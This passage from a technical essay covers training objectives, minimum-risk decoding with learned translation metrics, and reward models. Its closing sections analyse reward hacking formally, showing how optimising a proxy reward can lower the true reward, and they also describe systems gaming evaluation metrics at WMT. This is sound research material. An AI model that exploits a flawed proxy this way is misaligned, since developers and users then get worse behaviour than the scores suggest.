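1 + (1 − 2p)t

Let p be the probability of the most likely class and t the amount by which its score exceeds the others. Raising t lowers the average loss if p is above 1/2, so training moves the top class ahead, but increases the loss if p is below 1/2. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so the trained model gives all three classes the same score.

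Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, examines several multiclass versions of the support vector machine and proposes repairing the inconsistent ones by either bounding the scores or truncating the loss so that it can't grow without limit. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, credit Liu with the result that max-margin training is consistent for 0-1 loss only if one class always has at least half the probability. They prove that the same condition is sufficient for every metric loss.

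Their proof uses matrices, but the argument is short without them. Let m have probability p(m) ≥ 1/2. The maximum in S is at least as large as any single term in it, so for every other output v,

S(f, v) ≥ L(m, v) + f(m) − f(v)

S(f, m) ≥ L(m, v) + f(v) − f(m)

When both inequalities are multiplied by p(v) and summed over all v other than m, the scores cancel and the right-hand side becomes 2R(m). On the left-hand side, S(f, m) has total weight 1 − p(m), which is at most its weight p(m) in the average loss. The average loss is therefore at least 2R(m), whatever the scores. The scores f(v) = −L(m, v) reach this minimum, because the triangle inequality makes S(f, y) equal to 2L(m, y). If p(m) is above 1/2, some of the weight on S(f, m) is left over, so an average of exactly 2R(m) also requires S(f, m) = 0, which means that every minimiser ranks m first.

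The one-half rule for decoding needs the same two assumptions, a majority output and the triangle inequality. Under 0-1 loss, MAP decoding of the true posterior is optimal even when every output has probability below one half, but max-margin training can fail in that case. A different decoding rule can't generally repair the failure, because max-margin scores don't estimate probabilities. A model trained by cross-entropy does estimate them, so it can be used with MBR decoding instead.

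For some task losses, max-margin training is the more robust of the two. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that it is consistent for any posterior if the outputs are points in a tree (a branching network without loops) and the loss is the length of the path between them. The simplest case is absolute difference, where the outputs lie on a line. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.4 for 10, 0.3 for 20 and 0.3 for 21, MAP decoding returns 10, which has a risk of 6.3, while max-margin training leads to 20, which has a risk of 4.3. The average training loss is 8.6 with the scores −|20 − v|, twice the lowest risk, and 12.6 with the scores −|10 − v|.

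Few sequence losses are tree distances. Nowak-Vila and colleagues also show that consistency for every posterior requires the loss to meet two conditions. It must be a metric, and for any three outputs there must be an output that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. Edit distance fails the second condition when the vocabulary has at least two words, because the sentences "yes", "no" and "yes no" are all at distance 1 from each other and no other sentence lies between any two of them. It is an open question whether the conditions are also sufficient. Hamming loss over two yes-or-no labels satisfies them and is consistent, although it isn't a tree distance.

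Nowak-Vila and colleagues propose the restricted max-margin loss, which is consistent if the lowest-risk output always has a probability above zero. Edit distance breaks that condition too, because the lowest-risk output can be a sentence, such as ADC, with zero posterior probability. The max-min-margin loss in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) is consistent for every task loss, but computing it requires solving a minimisation inside a maximisation.

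### How training error converts into task error

Real training stops short of the minimum, so it also matters how much excess task loss can remain when the excess training loss is small. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, measure this with the calibration function H(ε). H(ε) is the smallest excess training loss, over all posteriors and allowed scores, at which the excess task loss can be ε or more. If H(0.1) is 0.002, an excess training loss below 0.002 on an input guarantees an excess task loss below 0.1 on that input. A guarantee for the average over inputs requires replacing H with a convex function that lies on or below it. Larger values of H give stronger guarantees, and a consistent loss has H(ε) above zero for every positive ε.

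The bound D ≥ g(Δ) from the work on mismatched posteriors is effectively a calibration function, with cross-entropy as the training loss and 0-1 loss as the task loss. Osokin and colleagues instead study a quadratic training loss, for which the ideal score of each output is minus its risk. The excess training loss is then half the average squared error of the scores over all k possible outputs.

Under 0-1 loss, suppose two sequences have probabilities (1 + ε)/2 and (1 − ε)/2. Moving each of their scores by ε/2 produces a tie, and the decoder may then pick the wrong sequence, at a cost of ε. Only two of the k scores are wrong, so the average squared error is just ε²/(2k), and the calibration function is

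H(ε) = ε²/(4k)

Since k grows exponentially with length, a model can have an almost perfect training loss and still choose the wrong sequence.

Now take Hamming loss over T yes-or-no labels, divided by T, and require each sequence's score to be a sum of one term per label. To add ε to the loss, the model could get every label wrong when the right value has probability (1 + ε)/2. This shifts each label's term by ε/(2T), and every sequence contains a term for every label, so the error appears throughout the k scores. The average squared error is ε²/(4T), which gives

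H(ε) = ε²/(8T)

With T = 20, there are about a million sequences. For ε = 0.1, the excess training loss must be below 6 × 10⁻⁵ under Hamming loss and below 2 × 10⁻⁹ under 0-1 loss.

Osokin and colleagues combine this with the convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses one new training example. Their constants together imply that the number of steps sufficient to guarantee an excess of ε grows as T⁸/ε⁴ for Hamming loss and as k⁴/ε⁴ for 0-1 loss. At T = 20, T⁸ is about 3 × 10¹⁰ and k⁴ is about 10²⁴. Only the bound for Hamming loss grows at a manageable rate with length. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and real training may need far fewer steps.

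Even for Hamming loss, H(ε) is at most ε²/(2k) if every sequence has its own free score, so the model has to share scores across sequences in addition to using a suitable task loss. The same applies when many strings count as one answer. With b equally large groups of equivalent strings and one score per group, H(ε) is ε²/(4b), however many strings each group contains.

Cross-entropy, however, doesn't have the quadratic loss's factor of 1/k. If the task loss lies between 0 and 1, MBR decoding with a model at divergence D from the true posterior has a regret of at most √(2D), for any number of outputs. With cross-entropy, it is hard to make D small for a whole sequence, because the divergence adds up over its symbols.

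Osokin and colleagues also argue that an inconsistent training loss is sometimes the better choice. Suppose 40% of the task loss depends on the exact string and 60% on its group. A model with one score per group can't learn which string in a group is best, and its calibration function is zero up to ε = 0.2. Above that, the function can be exponentially larger than for a consistent method, so the model reaches moderate accuracy much sooner, which may be enough for many purposes.

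### When the model cannot represent the data

All of these results assume a model flexible enough to match the true distribution. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study next-token training without that assumption, in particular how the error grows with the sequence length H (not the calibration function).

A common worry is that small errors compound. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens, only 37% of its 100-token outputs are free of mistakes, and some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that this is a fundamental limitation of generating text token by token. An earlier result that Rohatgi and colleagues build on shows that length alone is not the problem. Suppose training picks the most likely model from a finite set Π that contains the true distribution. With n training sequences and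 probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here D is the Hellinger distance between the distributions over whole sequences, so D² = Σ(√p − √q)². For any quality score between 0 and 1, the average score of the model's outputs is at most D below that of the true distribution. With a million candidate models, a million training sequences and δ = 0.05, D is at most 0.006 for sequences of any length.

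The guarantee no longer holds if the true distribution is not in the set. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token training can then pick a model whose squared distance from the true distribution is of order ε²H, capped at a constant, even when the best model in the set has a squared distance of at most ε².

Cross-entropy can be lower for a model whose outputs are further from the data. Suppose 99% of training documents consist entirely of the token "a", and 1% are corrupted and consist entirely of "b". Two candidate models choose each token independently, the first with a 1% chance of "b" and the second with a 0.01% chance. The second is much closer to the data, since 99% of its 100-token outputs are all "a", compared with 37% for the first. But cross-entropy is lower for the first, at 0.056 per token against 0.092, because the second gives the corrupted documents an extremely low probability.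 Minimising the training loss therefore turns corruption in a few documents into a small error rate in all of them, and the share of outputs containing an error grows with length. A model that could condition on the previous token would avoid this by learning that "b" follows "b".

Rohatgi and colleagues then ask how much of the growth is avoidable. They measure this with C, the trained model's squared distance divided by that of the best model in the set, ignoring error from limited data. In the worst case, ordinary next-token training makes C infinite, for example when a model gives zero probability to something in the data. A modified loss lowers C to roughly H, but it requires the probability that the text's source gave each token. A developer has these probabilities when training a small model to imitate a larger one, but not when training on human text.

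No training loss that adds up one term per token can guarantee a factor C better than proportional to H. A known statistical method can achieve a constant C from the data, but its optimisation problem is impractical. For a simple class of models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep C constant or even limit its growth to a power of log H. The proof doesn't rule out a factor such as √H, but their efficient algorithm improves on H only by a constant factor. With two possible tokens, it achieves about H/K for any fixed K, and it needs more computation as K increases.

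These worst-case results limit the guarantee that consistency provides, because with a restricted model the minimum of cross-entropy can be a poor choice for the task even with unlimited data. They don't measure how much this affects a given language model.

### Minimum-risk training

Minimum-risk training puts the task loss into the training objective. For an input with reference output y, it minimises the expected loss of an output drawn from the model:

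J = Σ_w q(w) L(y, w)

Statistical translation systems used the method widely before *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) applied it to neural ones. The loss L itself doesn't have to be differentiable, because J depends on the model's parameters only through the probabilities q(w), which change smoothly. The gradient is

∇J = Σ_w q(w) [L(y, w) − J] ∇log q(w)

Subtracting J inside the brackets doesn't change the sum, because the probabilities always add up to one. Each training step shifts probability from outputs with above-average loss to outputs with below-average loss.

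The average of J over the true posterior is the average risk Σ_w q(w) R(w). A flexible model minimises it by putting all of its probability on the output with the lowest risk. Minimum-risk training is therefore consistent for its own loss, and the trained model needs only MAP decoding, because its most probable output is already the one that MBR decoding would choose under the true posterior. In Corro's tagging example, a model that starts from the true posterior has an average of 1.115 wrong tags. At first, B B, B I and B O all gain probability. Once the average falls below 1.05, B I and B O lose probability until only B B remains.

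The drawback of minimum-risk training is that the model's probabilities no longer describe the posterior. A developer who later wants the fewest wrong sentences can't recover B I from such a model, but could from one trained by cross-entropy. However, minimum-risk training works better when the model is restricted. In the example of corrupted documents, the candidate with a 1% chance of "b" has an expected 1.98% of wrong tokens and the other has 1.01%, so minimum-risk training under Hamming loss selects the second, while cross-entropy selects the first.

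The sum over all outputs has too many terms to compute, so implementations draw a small set of samples and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives the usual formula, in which each sample's weight is proportional to q(w)^α, where α controls how much the most probable samples dominate. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 20 samples per sentence and α = 0.005, with one minus a smoothed BLEU score as the loss. At this α, a sample whose natural log-probability is higher by 100 gets only 1.65 times the weight, so the samples count almost equally. Outputs outside the sample have no direct effect on the gradient, so training affects them only through what they share with the sampled ones.

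*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) credits minimum-risk training with more natural translations, citing three earlier papers, and attributes this to a smaller gap between training and evaluation. But training on BLEU inflates BLEU scores, just as choosing outputs by BLEU does, so human judgements or a metric not used in training are a fairer test of any gain over likelihood training.

The same objective works with any function that scores an output. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* uses learned translation metrics as the loss, and reinforcement learning on a reward model follows the same gradient with the sign reversed. In both cases, consistency holds only for the learned score, and the model also learns any errors in that score.

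## Minimum-risk decoding with a learned quality metric

A learned score can also stand in for the true loss at decoding time, without retraining the model. Machine translation metrics such as COMET, MetricX and BLEURT are neural models trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. They take a translation and a reference as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence. Any of them can serve as the utility in MBR decoding.

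Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used BLEURT as the metric for minimum-risk decoding. For each source sentence, they drew 1,000 random translations from a translation model, scored each one against every sample as the reference, and returned the one with the highest average score. They kept duplicates in the sample, so a more probable translation counted more often as a reference.

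Scoring every candidate against every reference takes a million metric computations per sentence, but most of them are unnecessary. For English to German, five randomly chosen references per candidate still gave a large improvement in BLEURT over beam search. The quality of the candidates matters more than that of the references. Replacing only the references with samples from a weaker model lowered the BLEURT score from 79.0 to 76.2, while replacing only the candidates lowered it to 73.0.

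With enough samples, this method minimises risk under the metric, which is not the same as risk under human judgement. The metric also has to work in conditions unlike those it was built for. The references are machine samples, some of them very bad, and a search through 1,000 candidates can find strange translations that happen to score well.

### More samples do not reduce metric error

Ichihara and colleagues extend their regret bound to a decoder that has only an approximation u′ of the true utility u. They again assume that utilities are inner products of vectors with d numbers, and that the model reproduces the frequencies in |D| human outputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

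regret ≤ 4√(log(1/δ)/|D|) + 4√(log(1/δ)/n) + 2d·a

Here a is the largest distance between the true utility's vectors and the metric's. The first two terms go to zero as the human data and the samples grow, but the third does not change.

The third term is too large to be a useful estimate. With 768 dimensions, it exceeds 1 unless a is below 0.00065. The definition of a also compares the vectors of different outputs, so a isn't zero even for a perfect metric. If a instead compared the two vectors of the same output, and all vectors had length at most 1, the two utilities would differ by at most 2a on any pair of outputs. By the 2e bound, the metric's error would then add at most 4a to the regret, whatever the dimension.

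The inner-product assumption fails for COMET and MetricX, but the argument behind the 2e bound works for any metric. Let r(y) be the human rating of y on the metric's scale, û′(y) its average metric score, and b(y) = û′(y) − r(y) the amount by which the metric overstates it. If y* is the best candidate by human rating and ŷ the one with the highest average score, then

r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ b(ŷ) − b(y*)

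A constant error cancels, and errors that vary randomly between references mostly average out. The harmful errors are those that depend on the candidate.

For example, suppose a German sentence says that a bridge opened in 1936, and the model produces only two translations.

| Translation | Share of samples | Average metric score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Already in 1936 opened the bridge" | 90% | 0.895 | 0.90 |
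| "The bridge opened in 1963" | 10% | 0.955 | 0.40 |

The metric starts at 1 and subtracts 0.10 for clumsy wording and 0.05 if the year differs from the reference. People also subtract 0.10 for clumsy wording, but 0.60 for a wrong year. MBR decoding returns the fluent translation with the wrong year, with a regret of 0.50.

More references only make the two averages more precise. If the metric subtracted k for a different year, the scores would be 0.90 − 0.1k and 1 − 0.9k, so the right year would win only if k were above 0.125. Even if nearly every sample had the right year, k would have to be above 0.10, the penalty for clumsy wording. A confident model therefore can't make up for a metric that penalises a wrong year less than an awkward phrase. More samples can still help by adding a better candidate, such as "The bridge opened in 1936", which would score about 0.995 and win.

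The one-half rule fails in this example, since the clumsy translation has 90% of the probability but is not chosen. The rule requires the loss to be a metric, and 1 − u′ is not a metric. The clumsy translation has a loss of 0.10 against itself instead of zero, and the loss between the two translations is 0.05 or 0.15 depending on which is the reference. Real utilities have the same problems. Jinnai points out that those used in MBR decoding are often asymmetric and may violate the triangle inequality. In experiments by Freitag and colleagues, a human translation compared with itself got a BLEURT score of 0.963 instead of 1.

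### COMET's weakness on numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found this kind of error in COMET. They drew 100 translations for each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between English and German, and compared the translations that different utilities selected. In one translation selected with COMET, someone called Green left a band in 1980, but the year in the source was 1970. In several such cases, most of the samples had the right number.

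They then checked by hand the numbers that a script had flagged as mismatches. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU as the utility and 4.6% with chrF++, which measures overlap in words and characters. The share was 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version. COMET also did worse on people's names. For English to German, the F-measure for matching names in the reference was 70% with beam search, 62% with MBR decoding using BLEU or chrF++, and 53% to 54% with the two versions of COMET.

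To measure the metric's sensitivity directly, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to a human translation and recorded how much its average COMET score fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, whereas changing a random noun lowered it by 0.232. The score of a second human translation of the same sentence differed from that of the first by 0.111 on average, up or down. The drop from a wrong number was therefore only about a third of the ordinary difference between two human translations, which is the condition that leads the decoder to choose the wrong year in the bridge example.

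Retraining the metric fixed only part of the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names, roughly a tenth of the training data, and gave them lower ratings. With the largest penalty, MBR decoding made fewer mistakes with numbers and names, but at least one of the overlap metrics still did better on each of the four comparisons. The usual test of a metric, its correlation with human ratings of translation systems, would not have revealed the weakness, because the retrained metrics did almost exactly as well on it as the original, with an average difference of at most 0.006.

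A separate check for numbers takes little compute, but it has to allow for changes in format. The script wrongly flagged about 3% of all numbers, for instance when "3 pm" became "15:00".

### What human raters found

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in MBR outputs. Each major error counted 5 points and most minor ones 1, so a lower score is better. These are the results for English to German:

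| Output | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

In one translation direction, both versions of BLEURT produced significantly better translations than beam search. In the other, the improvement, from 0.345 to 0.272 with v0.2, was not significant. BLEURT v0.2 also scored the translations selected with it above the human translation, even though raters found less than a quarter as many error points in the human translation. Its scores could therefore no longer be used to measure the quality of the selected translations.

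With a weaker translation model, MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered professional ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, from 4.31 to 3.55. Choosing candidates with a quality estimation metric, which scores a translation against the source without a reference, also lowered ratings. On the stronger model's samples, translations chosen with two such metrics received ratings of 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding avoids such translations because it penalises candidates that differ from the other samples.

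More recent evidence is less favourable. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) sampled 128 translations per sentence from the large language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. Raters marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, and the same person rated all versions of a segment. Selecting by a single learned metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. It was significantly worse in a few cases, such as when MetricX was used for Chinese-to-English translation.

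On Chinese user reviews, MBR decoding with MetricX reduced the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36, and the total rose from 2.28 to 2.93. In one source sentence, for example, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX selected a translation in which the item was out of stock.

Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the earlier gains came from better fluency and style. Modern language models are already fluent, so selection can improve their output less and the metric's errors matter more. The error counts from Freitag and colleagues only partly support this explanation. MBR decoding reduced major errors in terminology from 151 to 98 and awkward phrasing from 66 to 46, but it also reduced mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7. The studies' baselines also differed. Greedy decoding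 with Gemini scored better than the professional reference translations in all six language pairs, whereas the beam search outputs from English to German had five times the error score of the human translation.

### Evaluating with a different metric

Choosing outputs with a metric inflates their scores on that metric, so researchers often report a different one. Kovacs and colleagues tested this safeguard by decoding with each metric and scoring the results with all the others. The table shows part of their results, averaged over language pairs. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for chrF, which measures character overlap. The third column is calculated from the second.

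| Utility for decoding | MetricX score | Share of MetricX's own gain | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | – | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 100% | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 74% | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 36% | 50.4 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 19% | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 4% | 58.6 |

MetricX-QE is the version of MetricX that needs no reference. Decoding with it improved the MetricX score by three quarters as much as decoding with MetricX itself. Some of an improvement like this could be real, but the raters judged the MetricX-QE translations worse than greedy ones, even though they scored higher than greedy ones on six other learned metrics.

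The second metric's bias depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the first. Suppose the two metrics' errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ. If selection picks translations that the first metric overrates by 0.10 on average, the second overrates them by about 0.10ρ. With ρ = 0.6, the second metric's scores will rise by about 0.06 even if the translations are no better. Its estimate of the improvement is unbiased only if ρ is zero.

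Metrics are likely to share errors when they learn from the same human ratings, build on the same pretrained language model or receive the same inputs. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's trouble with numbers comes from its underlying language model, XLM-R, which may represent different numbers in very similar ways. If so, other metrics built on XLM-R could have the same weakness. However, a metric's family name only roughly indicates which other metrics share its errors. In the example of the seller, XCOMET-XXL made the same mistake as MetricX, while COMET22 and a version of CometKiwi, both relatives of XCOMET, scored the wrong translation below the greedy one.

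Decoding with learned metrics lowers BLEU and chrF scores, but this doesn't necessarily mean the output is worse. In the results of Freitag and colleagues, BLEU fell by 9 points while human ratings improved. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF penalise any unusual wording, good or bad. A disagreement between learned and overlap metrics doesn't show which is right, but it is a good reason to collect human ratings.

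### Combining metrics

Kovacs and colleagues had more success combining metrics during decoding. They ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. The best combination mixed learned metrics with overlap metrics. Raters found its output significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it had the best score in five of the six language pairs.

The benefit again depends on how much the metrics' errors have in common. If k metrics have errors with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

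σ√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

If each metric's error has standard deviation σ, the error in the average of five metrics has standard deviation 0.45σ when the errors are uncorrelated, but 0.82σ when each pair has correlation ρ = 0.6. At that correlation, adding more metrics can't bring it below 0.77σ. Averaging doesn't reduce a weakness that all the metrics share.

The 2025 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, shows the limits of combining metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) averaged five scores for most language pairs, three from learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) and two from language models prompted to judge translations. They warned that the ranking could favour systems that use MBR decoding or quality estimation. Some entrants had optimised for the same metrics, learned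 metrics correlate strongly with one another, and a few teams had trained on the prompt for the language-model judges.

The human evaluation confirmed that the automatic ranking was biased. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, winning in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still good for its size of 7 billion parameters. Among systems limited to public data and at most 20 billion parameters, it was in the winning group for 10 language pairs.

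For translation from English to Czech and to Egyptian Arabic, all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both language-model judges scored Gemini higher. For Egyptian Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. Averaging the scores hid this warning sign because the three related metrics outweighed the two judges. Weighting each family of metrics equally would reduce the problem, but wouldn't help once entrants optimise for the judges too.

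*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes the team's switch to selecting translations by a round-robin vote, in which candidates compete directly with one another. According to the paper, this correlates much better with human judgements than standard methods of selecting by quality score, though the team was assessing its own system. Good metrics are also becoming easier to optimise against. The organisers' 2026 findings on evaluation systems, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", and any entrant can use an open model as a utility.

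### Using human raters

Of these safeguards, only human ratings don't depend on different metrics making unrelated errors. The ratings must cover translations chosen by the selection method itself, because ordinary translations, like those rated to train the metrics, may contain few of the mistakes that selection favours.

People's ratings are also noisy and expensive. Kovacs and colleagues could afford only one rater per translation, so each rater's habits affect the results, although having the same person rate all versions of a segment makes the comparison fairer. Comparing outputs with a human translation can't replace rating them, because the human translation may be poor. In the WMT 2025 evaluation, the human translation was in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs.

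Because human evaluation is expensive, the official results still depend partly on automatic metrics. WMT had 36 teams in 2025, and the organisers could typically afford human evaluation for 18 systems per language pair. They chose these by automatic ranking, taking first the eight best systems within the limits on size and data, then the best of the rest. Raters can correct the score of a system that the metrics overrate, but they may never see one that the metrics underrate, and its automatic rank then stands as the official result.

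## When the best output under a learned reward is truly the best

A reward model for a chatbot is also a learned metric, but developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers instead of ratings. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

1/(1 + exp(s(y′) − s(y)))

where s is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 75% of people prefer one answer to another, the fitted scores should differ by log 3, or about 1.1.

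The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 2.1 and 1.0 predict the same choices as 102.1 and 101.0. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change how well they fit the data. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another.

These constants have no effect on which outputs a system favours. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, so the constant cancels. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The solution is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each output a probability. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes it as a tilt of the original model towards high scores:

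π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β)

Adding a constant to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

The size of the differences is a bigger problem. It reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, which may have little to do with how much better that answer is. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, the scores should differ by log 99, or about 4.6, even though the typo hardly matters. So even a perfectly fitted reward model can misrepresent how much better people think one answer is than another.

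### Transformations that keep the optimum

Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change how policies rank by average score. With a KL penalty, when we multiply the scores we also have to multiply the penalty weight β by the same number to keep the same optimal policy. Doubling only the scores has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from the original model.

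A strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring non-negative scores, keeps the order of the outputs but not the distances between them. The best output stays the same, and so does every best-of-n choice. But the ranking of policies by average score can change. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the proxy squares these to give 0, 0.36 and 1. One policy always returns the middle answer, and another returns the best and the worst answer equally often. The first has the higher average true reward, 0.60 against 0.50, but the second has the higher average proxy score, 0.50 against 0.36. A developer who chose between the two policies by average proxy score would choose the worse one, even though the proxy ranks all three answers correctly.

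If training could move all the probability to the best answer, the distortion wouldn't matter. As β shrinks, the tilted policy concentrates on the outputs the proxy scores highest. Gans proves that the loss under a different objective then vanishes only if both objectives have the same best outputs. The best outputs can differ even when a reward measures every quality perfectly, if it weights them wrongly. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. The first wins by 0.81 to 0.76 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the second wins by 0.80 to 0.75 with equal weights.

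### When raising the proxy can never lower the true reward

A developer might want a stronger guarantee, that no change of policy can raise the average proxy score while lowering the average true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, though ties are allowed. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment of its probabilities (in technical terms, a set that contains an open set). On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same average reward.

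The theorem covers agents that take many actions in sequence, but for a single answer the proof is short. List the true rewards of all possible outputs, subtract their mean, and rescale the list to length one. Do the same for the proxy. Call the results r̂ and ŝ, and let c be their inner product, which is the correlation between the two rewards when every output counts equally. Now shift the policy's probabilities by a small multiple of ŝ − r̂. The entries of this list sum to zero, so the total probability stays at one. The average proxy score changes in proportion to

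ŝ · (ŝ − r̂) = 1 − c

and the average true reward in proportion to

r̂ · (ŝ − r̂) = c − 1

If c is below 1, the proxy score rises and the true reward falls. Only c = 1 prevents this, and it means the proxy equals the true reward times a positive number, plus a constant. In the example with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, the proxy is still hackable even though the correlation is 0.96.

The argument extends to many prompts if the policy can change separately on each one. The proxy can have a different additive constant for each prompt, as a Bradley–Terry reward does, but it must have the same multiplier on all of them. If it exaggerates differences on coding prompts relative to medical ones, some policy change will raise the average proxy score while gaining a little true reward on coding and losing more on medicine.

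Excluding bad policies doesn't avoid the theorem. Skalse and colleagues show that it still holds among only the policies close to the best one under the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic. In the same example, a policy that returns the best answer 90% of the time and the middle one 10% of the time has a true average reward of 0.96 and a proxy average of 0.936. A policy that returns the best answer 95% of the time and the worst one 5% of the time averages 0.95 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy average but lowers the true average, though only by 0.01.

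The definition counts that small loss as a failure, however unlikely an optimiser is to make such a move. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. A language model also doesn't meet the theorem's condition exactly, because it has far fewer parameters than possible outputs and so can't adjust every probability independently. For infinite sets of policies without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a useful unhackable proxy exists and one where none does.

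Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan that cleans more of those two rooms never cleans fewer rooms in total. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Small differences in value can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts all rooms equally is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

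The guarantee for the proxy that counts two rooms no longer holds once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, gives a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Training a language model adjusts probabilities, so it resembles the case of the randomising robot.

Skalse and colleagues also state that every reward has a useful unhackable partner on any finite set containing policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by excluding cases where all the policies' behaviours lie on a single line, such as when each policy is a mixture of the same two policies. In those cases, two rewards rank the policies either identically or in opposite orders, unless one reward is constant. The paper also derives the main theorem from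 a more general one about directions of policy change that raise one average and lower the other. The general theorem also applies when an agent has the right reward but a wrong model of how its environment works.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a guarantee by comparing just two policies, the reference policy and the one optimised for the proxy. The question then becomes the more practical one of whether optimisation made the system worse than it was at the start.

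### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers mostly evaluate reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as people do. A model with high accuracy can still give a bad answer the highest score. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers and the model ranks them all correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only the 999 pairs involving that answer are wrong, out of 499,500, so the accuracy is 99.8%. A model can also rank the best answer first with an accuracy of only 0.2%, if it reverses the order of all the others.

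Accuracy also depends on which pairs the test contains. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a strong reward model in place of human judgement and trained weaker ones on its preferences. One learned only from an existing dataset of answers by other models. It ranked 76.2% of the pairs in that dataset correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the language model it was meant to train. A second, trained only on that language model's answers, ranked 63.0% of the dataset pairs and 66.0% of the language model's pairs correctly. A leaderboard based on the dataset would place the first higher, although it is less accurate on the answers that training would start from.

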